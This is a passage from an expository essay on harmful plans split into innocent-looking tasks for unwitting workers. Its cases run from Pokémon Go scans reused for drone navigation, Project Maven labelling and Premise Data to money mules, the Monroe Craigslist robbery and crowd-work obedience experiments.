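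### Pokémon Go and military navigation

The spammers had a purpose in mind before they posted the first puzzle, but a company that runs a location game can collect the results first and find a new use for them years later.

Pokémon Go, released in 2016, sends players outdoors to find and catch cartoon creatures that appear in their phone's camera view. In 2021 the game began rewarding players who filmed real places, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*. Players had to opt in and upload each recording. Niantic, the company behind the game, used the scans to train AI models that recognise physical places. A machine with a camera can compare its view with such a model to work out where it is, even where satellite navigation fails.

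Niantic sold its games business to the Saudi-owned company Scopely in 2025 for $3.5 billion. A separate company, Niantic Spatial, kept the scans and the models. The collection contains 30 billion images, according to *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (Gioino, 2026). Other reports give 30 billion as the number of scans, but this is probably a mistake, since Niantic has said that each scan contains hundreds of images. At 300 images per scan, 30 billion images would be 100 million scans.

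One use for the models is guiding food deliveries. Coco Robotics has about 1,000 delivery robots in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. Tall buildings there interfere with satellite signals, and a robot that is several feet off may stop at the wrong door. Niantic Spatial told Gioino that it had built the first version of its positioning system from scans that players chose to make, but that no single source defines the model. Much of the newer data comes from its business customers.

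The military use attracted much more criticism. In December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a company whose software works out where drones and other aircraft are. Niantic Spatial's system does the same for people and vehicles on the ground. The companies planned to join the two systems so that a drone and a person below it could share coordinates when an enemy or anything else blocked the satellite signal. In the announcement they referred to "field teams" and "operators" and did not mention soldiers, but in an interview with a defence publication that month, Vantor's chief product officer talked about the "modern battle space".

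#### What the companies have said about the scans

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that Pokémon Go players had unknowingly helped to develop a system for military drones. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026) summarises the investigation. It was unclear at first how closely their scans were connected to the drones. Vantor denied that it would use Pokémon Go data directly, but would not tell Trouw whether the scans had helped to train the model it planned to use.

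About a week later, both companies told Taylor more clearly that Vantor had not received the scans under the partnership, but that Niantic had used them to train its foundation models. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its models are a product of this training and give no access to the original scans, which showed public places such as statues and fountains. It also said that players had submitted the scans voluntarily, that the scanning feature had ended, and that Pokémon Go no longer shares data with the company.

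This is a good answer to a player who worries that a drone operator might watch an old video of their street, but it barely addresses a player's objection to having helped at all. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, told Trouw that the system could not have progressed so quickly without the scans, and that players had contributed to military applications "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively". He added that it is hard to identify which parts of the model came from the game, because developers train such models on many datasets that can no longer be traced in the result. That makes it difficult to say how much any player contributed, and presumably just as difficult to remove one player's contribution.

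#### What the players knew

Players who scanned a statue knew they were filming it and sending the video to a company. Niantic says people who only walked around and played did not train any model, so not all of the hundreds of millions who downloaded the game were involved. Those who scanned had accepted terms of service, but Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch told Taylor that most people do not read long legal documents when they want to play a game. He wants regulators to ask whether a use of data is fair and reasonable, not only whether the user agreed to it.

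Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player who started in 2016, had never imagined a military use and called it "tragic". He could hardly have foreseen it from playing the game. Even Niantic seems to have still considered military use an open question in November 2024, when it announced the model. 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’* describes a talk that month by Brian McClendon, then a senior vice president at the company. A former British Army officer in the audience said that such a model would be "unbelievably useful" to armed forces and asked whether they might buy it. McClendon said he could "definitely see it". He thought a sale would be fine if they used the model as any consumer would, but that "adding amplitude to war" would be a problem. A spokesperson said that the project was months or years from being a product. The partnership with Vantor followed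 thirteen months later, and McClendon, by then Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, spoke for the company in the announcement.

None of this shows that Niantic had drones in mind when it began to reward players for scanning. If it did not, Pokémon Go is not a case of splitting up a harmful goal, because there was no such goal at the time. A player who asked in 2021 what the scans were for could have received an honest answer that later became incomplete. For the player, however, the result is much the same as if the company had hidden the purpose. A use that nobody has decided on yet may even be harder to guard against than a hidden one, because asking questions cannot reveal it.

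Whether the partnership is harmful depends partly on who uses the drones and what for, and some players would no doubt be glad to have helped. In June 2026 both companies said the partnership was still in its early stages, and the reports do not describe any attack that relied on it. Players could not choose to help robots but not drones, because a scan that helps a robot find the right door also improves a model that may help a drone.

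### The "quest game" in Kharkiv

In Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city that Russia has repeatedly attacked from the air, teenagers carried out tasks that looked much like a Pokémon Go scan. They received coordinates, went to the location, took photographs and videos, and wrote a short description of the area. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv who spied for FSB*, these were the rules of a "quest game" run by the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The players, aged 15 and 16, worked in two separate groups, and each group sent its material to an FSB handler in anonymous chats. UNN's *Teenagers performed FSB tasks under the guise of a quest game*, citing Ukraine's National Police, reports that the tasks came through a Telegram channel.

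The Ukrainian agency says Russian forces used the information for air strikes on the city. If so, this game led to far worse harm than the CAPTCHA relay did, and much more directly than anything that has come of the Pokémon Go scans. But the claim comes from one side in a war, and the agency did not name the strikes or explain how it connected them to the pictures. The Record's *Ukraine uncovers Russian spy network recruiting teens for espionage* treats the whole account as an allegation.

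It is also unclear how much the teenagers knew. The agency calls them agents and says the two groups operated separately to disguise their sabotage, which suggests it thinks they understood what they were doing. But it does not say what the handler told them, or whether any of them believed the quest was only a game. Some may have become suspicious only later, and members of the same group may have known different amounts.

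Officers caught the groups while they were photographing air defence sites near the city, and the locations would have been a strong hint of the purpose. Filming air defences for an anonymous contact during a war gives a teenager several reasons to worry that filming a fountain for points does not. To remain unaware of the purpose, the teenagers would have had to believe strongly in the game or decide not to think about it.

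The agency says that the groups also had instructions to burn transformers that kept trains carrying Ukrainian troops moving towards the eastern front. This task could not have looked innocent to anyone, because a person who sets fire to a transformer knows that it destroys equipment and could hurt people, even if they may not know whom it will help. Calling it a quest might make the act feel less serious, or make it easier for one teenager to persuade another. But the game could at most have disguised the reconnaissance, and perhaps got the teenagers used to following instructions before the handler asked for something worse.

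Investigators formally accused one group's organiser of sabotage under martial law and placed the suspect in custody. The agency says the suspect faces life imprisonment. Investigators said they were working to bring the other members to justice. They also identified the groups' contact as a police officer in Russia's Krasnodar region who cooperated with the FSB, and planned to accuse him in his absence.

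Separating the groups should have limited what either could reveal about the other, but it did not prevent the arrests, because both groups had to go in person to places that Ukrainian officers had good reason to watch. Recruiters in the city did not always disguise the tasks as games. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain underage enemy agents who detonated explosives* describes two 15-year-olds who set off explosives near Kharkiv police stations in December 2024. Russian recruiters had found them on Telegram channels where they were looking for "easy" money.

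## Paid tasks and errands whose purpose was hidden

An initiator who pays wages often doesn't need to disguise the task as a game. People expect an employer to tell them what the job is and what it pays, but few expect to learn who the final customer is, especially when the job takes a minute. Defence contractors and at least one armed robber have relied on this.

### Labelling images for Project Maven

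In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), which ran one of the largest micro-task platforms. Crowd workers marked the buildings, trees and other objects in the images. The Intercept (2019), which obtained emails about the job, reports that the labels were for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. Google was building software for it to help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to select any building on a screen and see the people, vehicles and other things linked to it.

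Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military, and said that most customers stayed anonymous. A former worker said the platform usually gave some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but did not name the company that would receive the data. A reason like that would also have been true of the Maven images. Figure Eight provided similar labelling for driverless cars, so a worker who outlined a tree could not tell from the tree which customer wanted the outline. Sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour.

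When Google's own employees learned about the contract, several resigned in protest, and others demanded that the company give up military work. Executives told them that the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract after the first phase.

Pleskow, an account executive, had not heard of any discontent among the crowd workers, but this is weak evidence that they did not mind. Account executives mostly deal with customers, and a labeller who read about Project Maven in the news would still not have known whether their own pictures were part of it. The protests at Google show that some people who knew the purpose would refuse to help, but Google's engineers could find other jobs more easily than someone earning a dollar an hour.

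Splitting the work can hide the purpose even when the material is sensitive. Ismail, the Somali transcriber who worked for Appen, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that one two-minute recording might be of someone in a market and the next of someone saying that security in the city was poor. The recordings did not follow on from each other. Appen sent back work with mistakes, so he had to listen to some sentences three or four times, but this did not help him work out what the project was for.

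Appen held a military contract for transcribed Somali telephone conversations. It also supplied language data under a $145,000 contract that mentioned the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane that intercepts communications. The reporters found no evidence connecting the Somali contracts with the plane, and they could not find out how the military used any of the data. They sent freedom of information requests to several military units, one of which returned 720 pages with every word blacked out.

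### Premise Data

Premise Data, a San Francisco company launched in 2013, had a phone app that paid users to photograph shops, hospitals and places of worship, count the cash machines in an area, or answer surveys. A task that took a few minutes might pay five to ten cents, according to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Users in Afghanistan told the Journal they typically got about 25 cents. By 2019 the app had about 600,000 contributors in 43 countries.

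The company first collected data for development agencies and charities, and about half of its clients were private businesses. It later also worked for the US military, and earned at least $5 million from military projects between 2017 and 2021. The company disclosed in its privacy policy that some clients might be governments, but the app did not show users which client had requested each photograph.

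In 2019 Premise offered its services to an American special operations task force in Afghanistan. Gizmodo reports that Premise wrote in its proposal that it could design jobs to "safeguard true intent". The company later said that the proposal only described what it might do, not its real work for military clients.

In another document, Premise described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops or electricity lines, that would give contributors a reason to move around while their phones collected data in the background. Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals can help an army track a target or jam communications. In the elephant example, the poachers need to know how many elephants are in each picture, but here the client might never look at the number of bus stops. A contributor who wondered why anyone would want that number would miss the task's purpose, which was to collect phone data along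 the way.

Some contributors became suspicious. Premise posted several tasks that involved photographing Shiite mosques in a part of western Kabul that Islamic State had attacked repeatedly. One user thought the work might be spying and didn't do those tasks. Premise replied that photographing religious buildings was a standard task it gave contributors around the world, and only ever from outside. Both accounts could be true, because a photograph that is routine in one city may be dangerous in another. The user in Kabul knew the neighbourhood, but the app gave him less information about the client.

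Workers can also be in danger even when a task's purpose is fairly mundane. In 2019 Premise asked people in Ukraine to photograph fields near Odesa and Kyiv. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which reprints part of a later Journal report, describes how armed soldiers chased off one contributor because the field was next to a military checkpoint. The contractor Descartes Labs wanted the photos to test whether its software could distinguish barley from wheat in satellite images, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned of the checkpoint.

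After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Premise's workers in Ukraine faced the much more serious accusation that they were Russian agents using the app to help target military strikes. Ukraine briefly banned the app. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Premise's chief executive, Maury Blackman, replied that contributors gathered only publicly accessible data. His reply addresses the charge of stealing secrets but does little for a worker whom a soldier finds photographing a field. That worker cannot prove that the task is innocent, because Premise has not told them its purpose.

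Some of the company's other clients may not have known about its military work either. Poulson, who has written about Premise's court papers, reports that the company sued a former employee in April 2019, alleging that he had interfered with its contract with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation by telling the foundation about its work for military and intelligence agencies. Premise had not broken any law by keeping quiet about its clients.

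### Buying web abuse by the piece

Employers on freelance sites have often been much more open about requesting improper work. For *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, collected 842,199 job postings from Freelancer.com, dated February 2004 to April 2011, and sorted a random sample of 2,000 by hand. They classed 29.2% as "dirty", 65.4% as legitimate and the rest as unclear.

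The dirty jobs included creating email accounts in bulk, solving CAPTCHAs and collecting fake friends on social networks. The largest group aimed to raise websites' search rankings, often by writing articles or placing links. The researchers posted 15 jobs of their own to find out what such work cost, and received 228 bids. Typical prices were 7 cents for a Gmail account, 2.6 cents for a Facebook friend and $3 for a 500-word article.

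The 29.2% figure covers jobs that could support the abuse of websites, whether or not they harmed anyone. It includes a small number of jobs that asked for links by methods search engines accept. It may also leave out some abusive jobs, because the researchers could not see the details of jobs reserved for one particular worker and usually counted them as legitimate.

These jobs were often parts of a larger operation. One person would create accounts, which a spammer would use to send advertisements written by a third person. But the work seems to have been divided more for price and convenience than for concealment. Buyers described the abusive part in public, and some of the workers who replied ran their own web shops for that kind of work. Someone who sells Gmail accounts by the thousand may not know which products a buyer will advertise, but can hardly think the accounts are for personal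 use. The writer of a $3 article is more likely to have been unaware of the purpose, since many honest websites also buy cheap articles.

Nine years later, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino at the US Federal Trade Commission studied three smaller micro-task platforms, JobBoy, Microworkers and Minijobz. *Bad Job* covers 2,609 campaigns recorded over a month in early 2020. A campaign is a request for many people to do the same task. Employers wanted to influence search results in 1,526 campaigns and wanted social media activity in 1,300, and many campaigns asked for both. Other campaigns had workers write reviews, put products in online shopping baskets or mark emails as "not spam".

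Workers completed about 93,000 tasks that month for a total of roughly $13,200, or about 14 cents each. Based on the employers' estimates of how long the tasks took, workers earned about $1.05 an hour.

Many of these tasks are closer to a split plan than the jobs on Freelancer.com are. A typical employer told workers to search Google for a certain phrase, click on a particular result and perhaps stay on the page for a while. This is ordinary and unobjectionable when one person does it once. It becomes deceptive only when hundreds of paid visitors make a website look more popular than it is. One employer posted 875 of the search campaigns, most of them promoting the same online cheque-writing service, with slightly different instructions and search terms.

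It is hard to say how many of the workers understood this, because Yeung and colleagues studied the campaigns and did not interview the people who accepted them. Someone who has been paid to click on the same company's website twenty times has probably guessed that the company wants to look popular, but a newcomer might take the first such task for a test of the site. There is less doubt about the workers who wrote reviews. Of 183 campaigns that asked for written reviews, only six explicitly told workers to disclose that they were being paid. A worker who leaves that out of a review knows that its readers will be misled, even without knowing the employer's larger plan.

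Larger platforms may have pushed some abusive work elsewhere. Yeung and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of abusive campaigns on Mechanical Turk fell from 41% in 2010 to 12% in 2011, while 70% to 95% of campaigns on four smaller American sites were malicious. Buyers on those smaller sites had little need to disguise what they wanted.

### The decoys in Monroe

The robber in Monroe, a small town in Washington State, needed people to turn up in person and could not have told them why. On 30 September 2008, about a dozen men gathered in a car park beside a Bank of America branch. They had answered an advertisement on Craigslist, a classified ads website, for work on a town clean-up. Sarah Netter (2008) reports in *Wash. Man Pulls Off Robbery Using Craigslist, Pepper Spray* that the employer wanted 15 to 20 men for a project called "Restore Monroe".

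The advertised pay was $28.50 an hour for nine days, well above the usual rate. According to HeraldNet's *Craigslist ad linked to Brinks heist in Monroe*, applicants had to bring safety glasses, a mask, a yellow vest and a blue long-sleeved shirt, all of which would be reasonable for outdoor maintenance. But there was no clean-up project, and nobody met the men when they arrived. One of them, who gave his name as Mike, told a local television station that he and the others thought they had been stood up.

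Anthony Curcio, a 28-year-old former estate agent with debts and an addiction to painkillers, used an advertisement to get a dozen men to wear blue shirts and yellow vests, so that police looking for a robber in that outfit would find many matches. He wore the same outfit himself. At about eleven o'clock he pepper-sprayed an armoured-car guard in the face, took $400,000 and ran to a nearby creek, where he had prepared an escape by water.

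According to HeraldNet's early report, the decoys in the car park did not mislead the police, because witnesses saw which way the robber ran. The plan failed because, weeks before the robbery, a homeless man had found a wig, a vest and other items behind a rubbish bin near the bank, then seen a driver collect them and written down the car's number plate. SecurityInfoWatch's *Bizarre 'Craigslist' bank heist ends with arrest* describes how the police traced the car to Curcio and matched his DNA to the mask he had dropped during the robbery.

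Curcio pleaded guilty, and a federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison. *Man earns six-year sentence for armored car robbery* (HeraldNet, 2010) reports that this was a year more than prosecutors had recommended, partly because the guards might have shot one of the decoys. The judge therefore treated the decoys as people Curcio had endangered. Their work clothes could have got them killed, and they had lost a morning and received no wages.

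Each decoy did something innocent, and one decoy alone would have been useless, because the trick depended on several men who looked alike being in one place. Monroe is therefore a real example of parts that meet at one place and time. But the decoys provided only a distraction. Curcio watched the deliveries, attacked the guard and carried off the money himself, because he could not have disguised those tasks as landscaping work.

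### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport and smeared a poison on his face. He died within two hours. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show.

Aisyah's lawyer told the court how she had come to believe this. Associated Press' *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks* reports that a North Korean named Ri Ji U, who called himself James and claimed to be Japanese, recruited her on 5 January. She played her first pranks in a shopping mall that day for 400 ringgit, or about $102. She worked on five of the next ten days, at the airport and in hotels and malls, for 650 ringgit a day. James also gave her 1,500 ringgit for a flight to Cambodia.

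If that account is right, the initiator hid the purpose by repetition. James would have given one woman the same kind of harmless job again and again, until she had no reason to expect the next one to be different, whereas a burglar who splits up the watching of a house gives each stranger a different small task. Nobody had to hide the act itself from her, only what was on her hands.

Prosecutors relied on much the same history but argued that the women knew they were handling poison. They said four North Korean men had recruited and trained the women and supplied the poison. The rehearsals in shopping malls don't settle the matter, because they could have been practice for either an assassination or a prank show. Aisyah's photographs and videos of James are better evidence for her side, because she had posted them on Facebook, which a conspirator would be unlikely to do. The chief police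 investigator admitted in court that he had not looked into them.

In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, said the prank story had not persuaded him. Global News' *Trial to continue for accused women* (2018) reports that he inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four men. He relied partly on security footage that showed both women looking tense as they hurried to separate washrooms after the attack, and seeming relaxed after washing their hands. He took this to mean that they knew the substance was dangerous. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone who had just smeared a stranger's face as a joke would also want to get away and wash.

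The judge found enough evidence to require the women to present their defence, but the case ended before the court decided whether either of them had believed she was taking part in a prank. In March 2019 the attorney general dropped the murder charge against Aisyah after lobbying by the Indonesian government. Prosecutors refused to do the same for Huong but later accepted her guilty plea to a lesser charge of causing injury. Associated Press' *Vietnamese woman accused in Kim Jong Nam's killing is released* (2019) reports that she received 40 months in prison, counted from her arrest, and was released early for good behaviour on 3 May.

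The four North Koreans left Malaysia on the day of the killing, and none was in custody when the case closed. Evans Revere, a former American diplomat quoted by TIME, concluded that the planners had "gotten away with it". Malaysia never officially accused North Korea, and the judge said he could not rule out a political assassination but had found no concrete evidence of one.

### Money and parcel mules

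Criminals use deceived workers far more often to move money and goods. A money mule passes on stolen money through a bank account or in cash. A parcel mule receives goods bought with a stolen card and posts them to another address. In both cases, the mule's name and address appear in place of the criminal's.

Latvian police arrested 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October 2026, including a man born in 1959. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports that, according to the police, a criminal group had hired him to collect cash from fraud victims and deliver it to addresses a member gave him. He also carried money out of the country. Several victims had put their savings into a fake investment scheme after seeing advertisements with AI-generated videos of public officials.

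The man said that a foreign company had offered him a job, that he had never met his employer, and that he had received all his instructions remotely. Many honest jobs now begin that way, but fewer involve collecting other people's cash by hand, and a court may ask why he did not find this strange. Still, he could do his part without knowing about the fraudulent advertisements, and the victims who handed over their money may have been as sure as he was that the company was real.

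Parcel mules often believe they have found a regular job, and the criminals tend to cheat them as well. Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) analysed these schemes with an FBI investigator in *Drops for Stuff*. In their summary of the study, *An Analysis of Reshipping Mule Scams* (Bentham's Gaze), they write that the mules are usually never paid. The operator stops contacting them after their first month and hires new ones. The mules have also sent copies of their identity documents, which the criminals can use to impersonate them.

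Dropping a mule after four weeks without pay saves the wages and also limits how much the mule can find out. Someone who forwards parcels for a year has time to notice that the names on the labels keep changing, or to be visited by the police. A mule who is dropped after four weeks will probably first suspect the employer of not paying, and only later wonder about the parcels.

In 2023, police forces from 26 countries, working with Europol, identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The police arrested 1,013 people, fewer than one for every ten mules identified. These totals do not separate people who believed they had a real job from people who lent out a bank account for a fee and asked no questions, though the two groups deserve very different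 treatment.

Some mules clearly belong to the organisation. In July 2026 Spanish police broke up a network that had defrauded victims of €140 million and moved the money through at least 800 bank accounts. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) describes the network's 67 money mules as "external accomplices", which implies that they knew at least part of what they were doing. The police arrested four people in Spain, Portugal and Panama. Signs of money laundering at 19 companies had led them to the group before any mule exposed it.

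### Sorting the cases

Very few of these cases fit the pattern of the burglar who sends out three strangers, in which the initiator both splits up the work and hides its purpose. An initiator can do either one with little or none of the other.

#### Several innocent parts

Project Maven, Appen and Premise combined many harmless answers from people who did not know the purpose. These are the largest and best documented examples, but their clients had lawful aims, and many of the workers might have agreed to help if asked. The Toloka tasks that helped train Moscow's face-recognition software are similar, but the harm is easier to see because the software was used against protesters. Search manipulation also combines many innocent acts. Its purpose is dishonest but rarely dangerous, and an unknown share of the workers have guessed it.

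Monroe is the only violent crime among these cases in which several strangers each did something innocent and the initiator needed all of them together. The strangers were meant to serve as decoys, but this did not work. An FBI spokeswoman who had investigated bank robberies for 15 years told HeraldNet that she had never heard of such a thing. HeraldNet and Brad Garrett, a former FBI agent who was a consultant for ABC News, both compared the plan to *The Thomas Crown Affair*, a 1999 film in which an art thief fills a museum with men dressed like himself.

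#### One person deceived about one act

The airport killing belongs here if the women's account is true. Each of the two women did nearly the whole of the harmful act, and each could have been deceived even if the other had known the purpose. The cases of the Latvian courier and many parcel mules are similar. Their tasks are harmful on their own, or would look harmful to them if they knew where the money and parcels came from, so the initiator needs one convincing lie to hide this. The workers could not discover the purpose by comparing notes, although talking to a sceptical friend might expose the lie.

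#### People who suspected or knew

The sellers of bulk accounts on Freelancer.com knew they were helping someone abuse a website, and many of the mules presumably did too. The Kabul user, however, was suspicious of the mosque tasks and so left them alone.

People who commit sabotage for money usually know that they are doing harm, as did the two 15-year-olds who set off explosives near police stations in Kharkiv. In such cases, as in the "quest" in the same city, compartmentalisation hides the recruiter's identity and the wider plan far better than it hides the harm.

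#### How rare the split plan is

Plans built from several innocent parts are very rare among recorded crimes that caused serious harm. This may be partly because such plans are hard to detect. If one succeeded, its workers would not know of a crime to report, and the police might never look for them. The Monroe plan was discovered partly because the decoys were standing next to the robbery when it happened.

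Probably few people try this, because telling one person one lie takes less work than dividing a plan among a dozen strangers and making sure they all turn up. Often no lie is needed, because somebody will knowingly do the job for very little money. For example, a buyer can get a fake account for seven cents from a seller who knows what it is for, so the buyer has little to gain by deceiving a seller who doesn't.

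## What workers notice and what they will do for pay

Researchers have measured how many people will knowingly do improper work for small sums by offering Mechanical Turk workers real jobs that varied in how wrong they looked and counting who went ahead. It is much harder to measure how many would notice a harmful purpose behind a job that looks fine, because counting refusals can't distinguish workers who suspect nothing from those who suspect something but do the task anyway for the money.

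### Jobs that looked wrong

In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested whether one task could pay workers to interfere with another. They posted the two tasks under different requester names so that the tasks seemed to come from unrelated people. The first task sent workers to the second, which asked them to type the text in a picture. Each task paid five cents. The study had 1,140 workers, with at least 140 in each version. In the simplest version, workers only had to do the second task, come back and click "done", and 73.8% did so.

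In other versions, workers had to submit the text they had read. 62.1% did so when the picture was an obviously fake credit card, with a number starting 01234 and the name "Card Holder", compared with 32.8% when it was a photograph of a card that looked real. The second card was also fake, but workers could not know that. The typing and the pay were the same, so the difference presumably came from what workers thought they were helping someone do.

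Lasecki and colleagues conclude that workers will join an attack that looks innocent as readily as they will do an ordinary task. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. The gap between 62.1% for the fake card and 73.8% was not statistically significant, but the fake card did significantly worse than a handwriting task for which 78% came back, so even the fake card may have put some people off.

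A second experiment was closer to the situation of an unwitting worker. The picture showed a badly written word that could be "fun", "sun" or "gun". Workers who weren't told what to type most often guessed "gun". When workers were told in the first task to type "sun", 75% completed the task, about as many as in the simplest version, and "sun" became the most common answer. The word was really "fun", so these workers were giving a stranger a false result, but they couldn't have known that from anything on the screen.

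The researchers then told workers to type "sun" for a word that clearly read "length". Fewer people completed this version, and only 28% of those who did typed "sun". The rest typed the correct word instead. Workers could resist when they could see from the picture that the instruction was wrong. An initiator who splits up a plan tries to avoid giving workers that kind of evidence.

The experiment did not establish why people dropped out. Some may have objected to stealing card details, while others may have feared losing their accounts or thought that such a requester would not pay. Many of the refusals were not firm. A follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), again found that about a third of workers would hand over information that looked sensitive, and that raising the pay doubled the number.

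Harris (2011), in *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap*, explored how crowd work could bypass ordinary ethical standards, and noted that participants may or may not know of the unethical aim. Harris and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, surveyed crowd workers and found them reluctant to do unethical tasks. They then ran an experiment on what might lead workers to violate privacy knowingly. Survey answers, however, can be a poor guide to what people do when offered the job.

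The best evidence of that gap comes from *Disinformation for Hire* (Cohn, Stoop and Rahman, 2022). In February 2021 the researchers hired 1,200 American workers on Mechanical Turk, at $1.20 each, to draw a graph of Covid-19 infections in California from a table of official figures. Five days later they offered the same people a second job, with no hint that it was an experiment. One group had to graph Covid-19 deaths accurately, while another had to falsify the numbers so that the curve looked flatter. The researchers told both groups that the graph would appear on Facebook and Twitter, but never posted it.

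The accurate job attracted 70% of the workers and the false one 61%. Those who did the false one lowered the death figure by 52% on average. In a third group, offered the accurate job at half the pay, only 51% completed it, so halving the wage put off more people than asking them to lie about a pandemic did.

Since 30% of workers turned down the honest job, Cohn and colleagues assume that the same share of those offered the false job were busy or had lost interest. On that assumption, 61 of every 70 available workers, or 87%, were willing to falsify the graph, and 13% refused on ethical grounds. When the researchers showed the instructions to a separate set of workers with similar experience, 62.6% said they would take the false job and 88.8% the honest one. By the same calculation, about 30% of available workers would have refused to falsify the graph, more than twice the 13% who did.

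In the separate group, 44.8% of those who saw the false job called it morally unacceptable. (The paper's introduction mistakenly calls this a majority.) If the workers in the main experiment had similar views, many of them drew a graph even though they thought it was morally wrong to do so.

These experiments show much less about how well workers detect a hidden purpose because, for instance, the instructions for the false graph stated exactly what was wrong with it.

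### Running a stranger's program

Workers who took a job advertised in September 2010 as "get paid to do nothing" were told far less. For *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues asked them to download a program and run it for an hour on their own computers. The researchers said it was part of the "CMU Distributed Computing Project", which did not exist, and did not say what it did. The program ran a timer and collected some information about the computer, but it could have been malicious software. The researchers raised the pay every week for five weeks and allowed each person to take part only once.

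| Pay | Saw the task | Ran the program | Share who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

About a fifth of the people who saw the task ran the program, whether the pay was one cent or ten. The share rose only when the pay reached fifty cents. On newer versions of Windows, half of the downloads set off a warning that the program required full control of the computer, but the warning made no measurable difference to how many people ran it.

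The higher pay seems to have attracted cautious people who would have ignored the job for less. In a survey of 513 people who had finished the job, those paid fifty cents or a dollar rated such programs as more dangerous than those paid less did (2.92 against 2.43 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows.

About 70% of those surveyed understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous. The survey left out workers who saw the task and turned it down, so it does not show that 70% of all Mechanical Turk workers would knowingly take the risk. Only 17 of the 965 people who ran the program used a virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits the damage a program can do. Some of the 17 may have used one only because they had Macs and needed to run Windows.

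Kanich, Checkoway and Mowery, in *Putting Out a HIT*, got a similar result from a survey about antivirus software. Of the workers who completed the survey, 38% also ran a program for a bonus of one to fifteen cents. But these workers had better reason to trust the request, since the researchers explained what the program was for and invited people to read its code first.

The workers in the earlier experiment also had some reason for trust, because they had all clicked through a consent form for a research study. Christin and colleagues rightly reply that a criminal could easily have copied such a form, and that nothing else connected the task to a university. Still, the job really was research, and it was reasonable for a worker to guess that from the form.

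The risk also fell largely on the workers, though criminals use hijacked computers to attack other people too. Someone who risks their own laptop for a dollar might be more careful with a stranger's safety. Even so, this job resembles a sub-task in a split plan more closely than the false graph does. The workers were aware that they did not know what they were helping with, and many thought it might be dangerous. A lawyer might call this wilful blindness if they had deliberately avoided finding out, but most had no practical way to find out.

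### Milgram's supporting role

Each worker in a split plan also does only part of the harm, and usually not the worst part. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested a version of this in his obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Participants thought they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter told them to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The learner was an actor in the next room and the shocks were fake, but participants could hear him scream.

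In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, where participants pressed the shock switches themselves, 25 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, the participant only read out the words that the learner had to remember, while a second "teacher", also an actor, gave the shocks. There, 37 of 40 continued to the end, according to the figures that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) collected from the whole series in *Meta-Milgram*.

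The result is about tolerating harm, not failing to notice it. These participants could hear the screams through the wall and knew which word had led to which shock. A worker who counts parking spaces for a burglar gets no such sign of harm, so he isn't choosing to tolerate it.

Besides having a supporting role, the participant in this variation had a companion who kept giving shocks, which may have made the procedure seem more normal. Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 of Milgram's variations, with 740 participants, and list indirect involvement among eight factors that affected obedience. But only this variation involved an indirect role, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the companion.

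Several other variations suggest that a distant initiator would have less influence than Milgram's experimenter did. When the experimenter was called away and left a telephone number, only 9 of 40 participants continued to the end. When he left recorded instructions, 15 did. A micro-task worker has never met the requester and can leave by closing a browser window.

This may matter a lot if people obeyed Milgram partly to avoid a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe research that sorted Milgram's variations by whether stopping meant openly defying the experimenter. On average, about 55% of participants continued to the end when stopping required open defiance, compared with 11% when it did not. Grzyb and Dolinski still favour Milgram's explanation, that people who take orders from an authority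 stop feeling fully responsible for what they do. On that view, a worker might feel less responsible for a task that came from an employer, even one they never saw.

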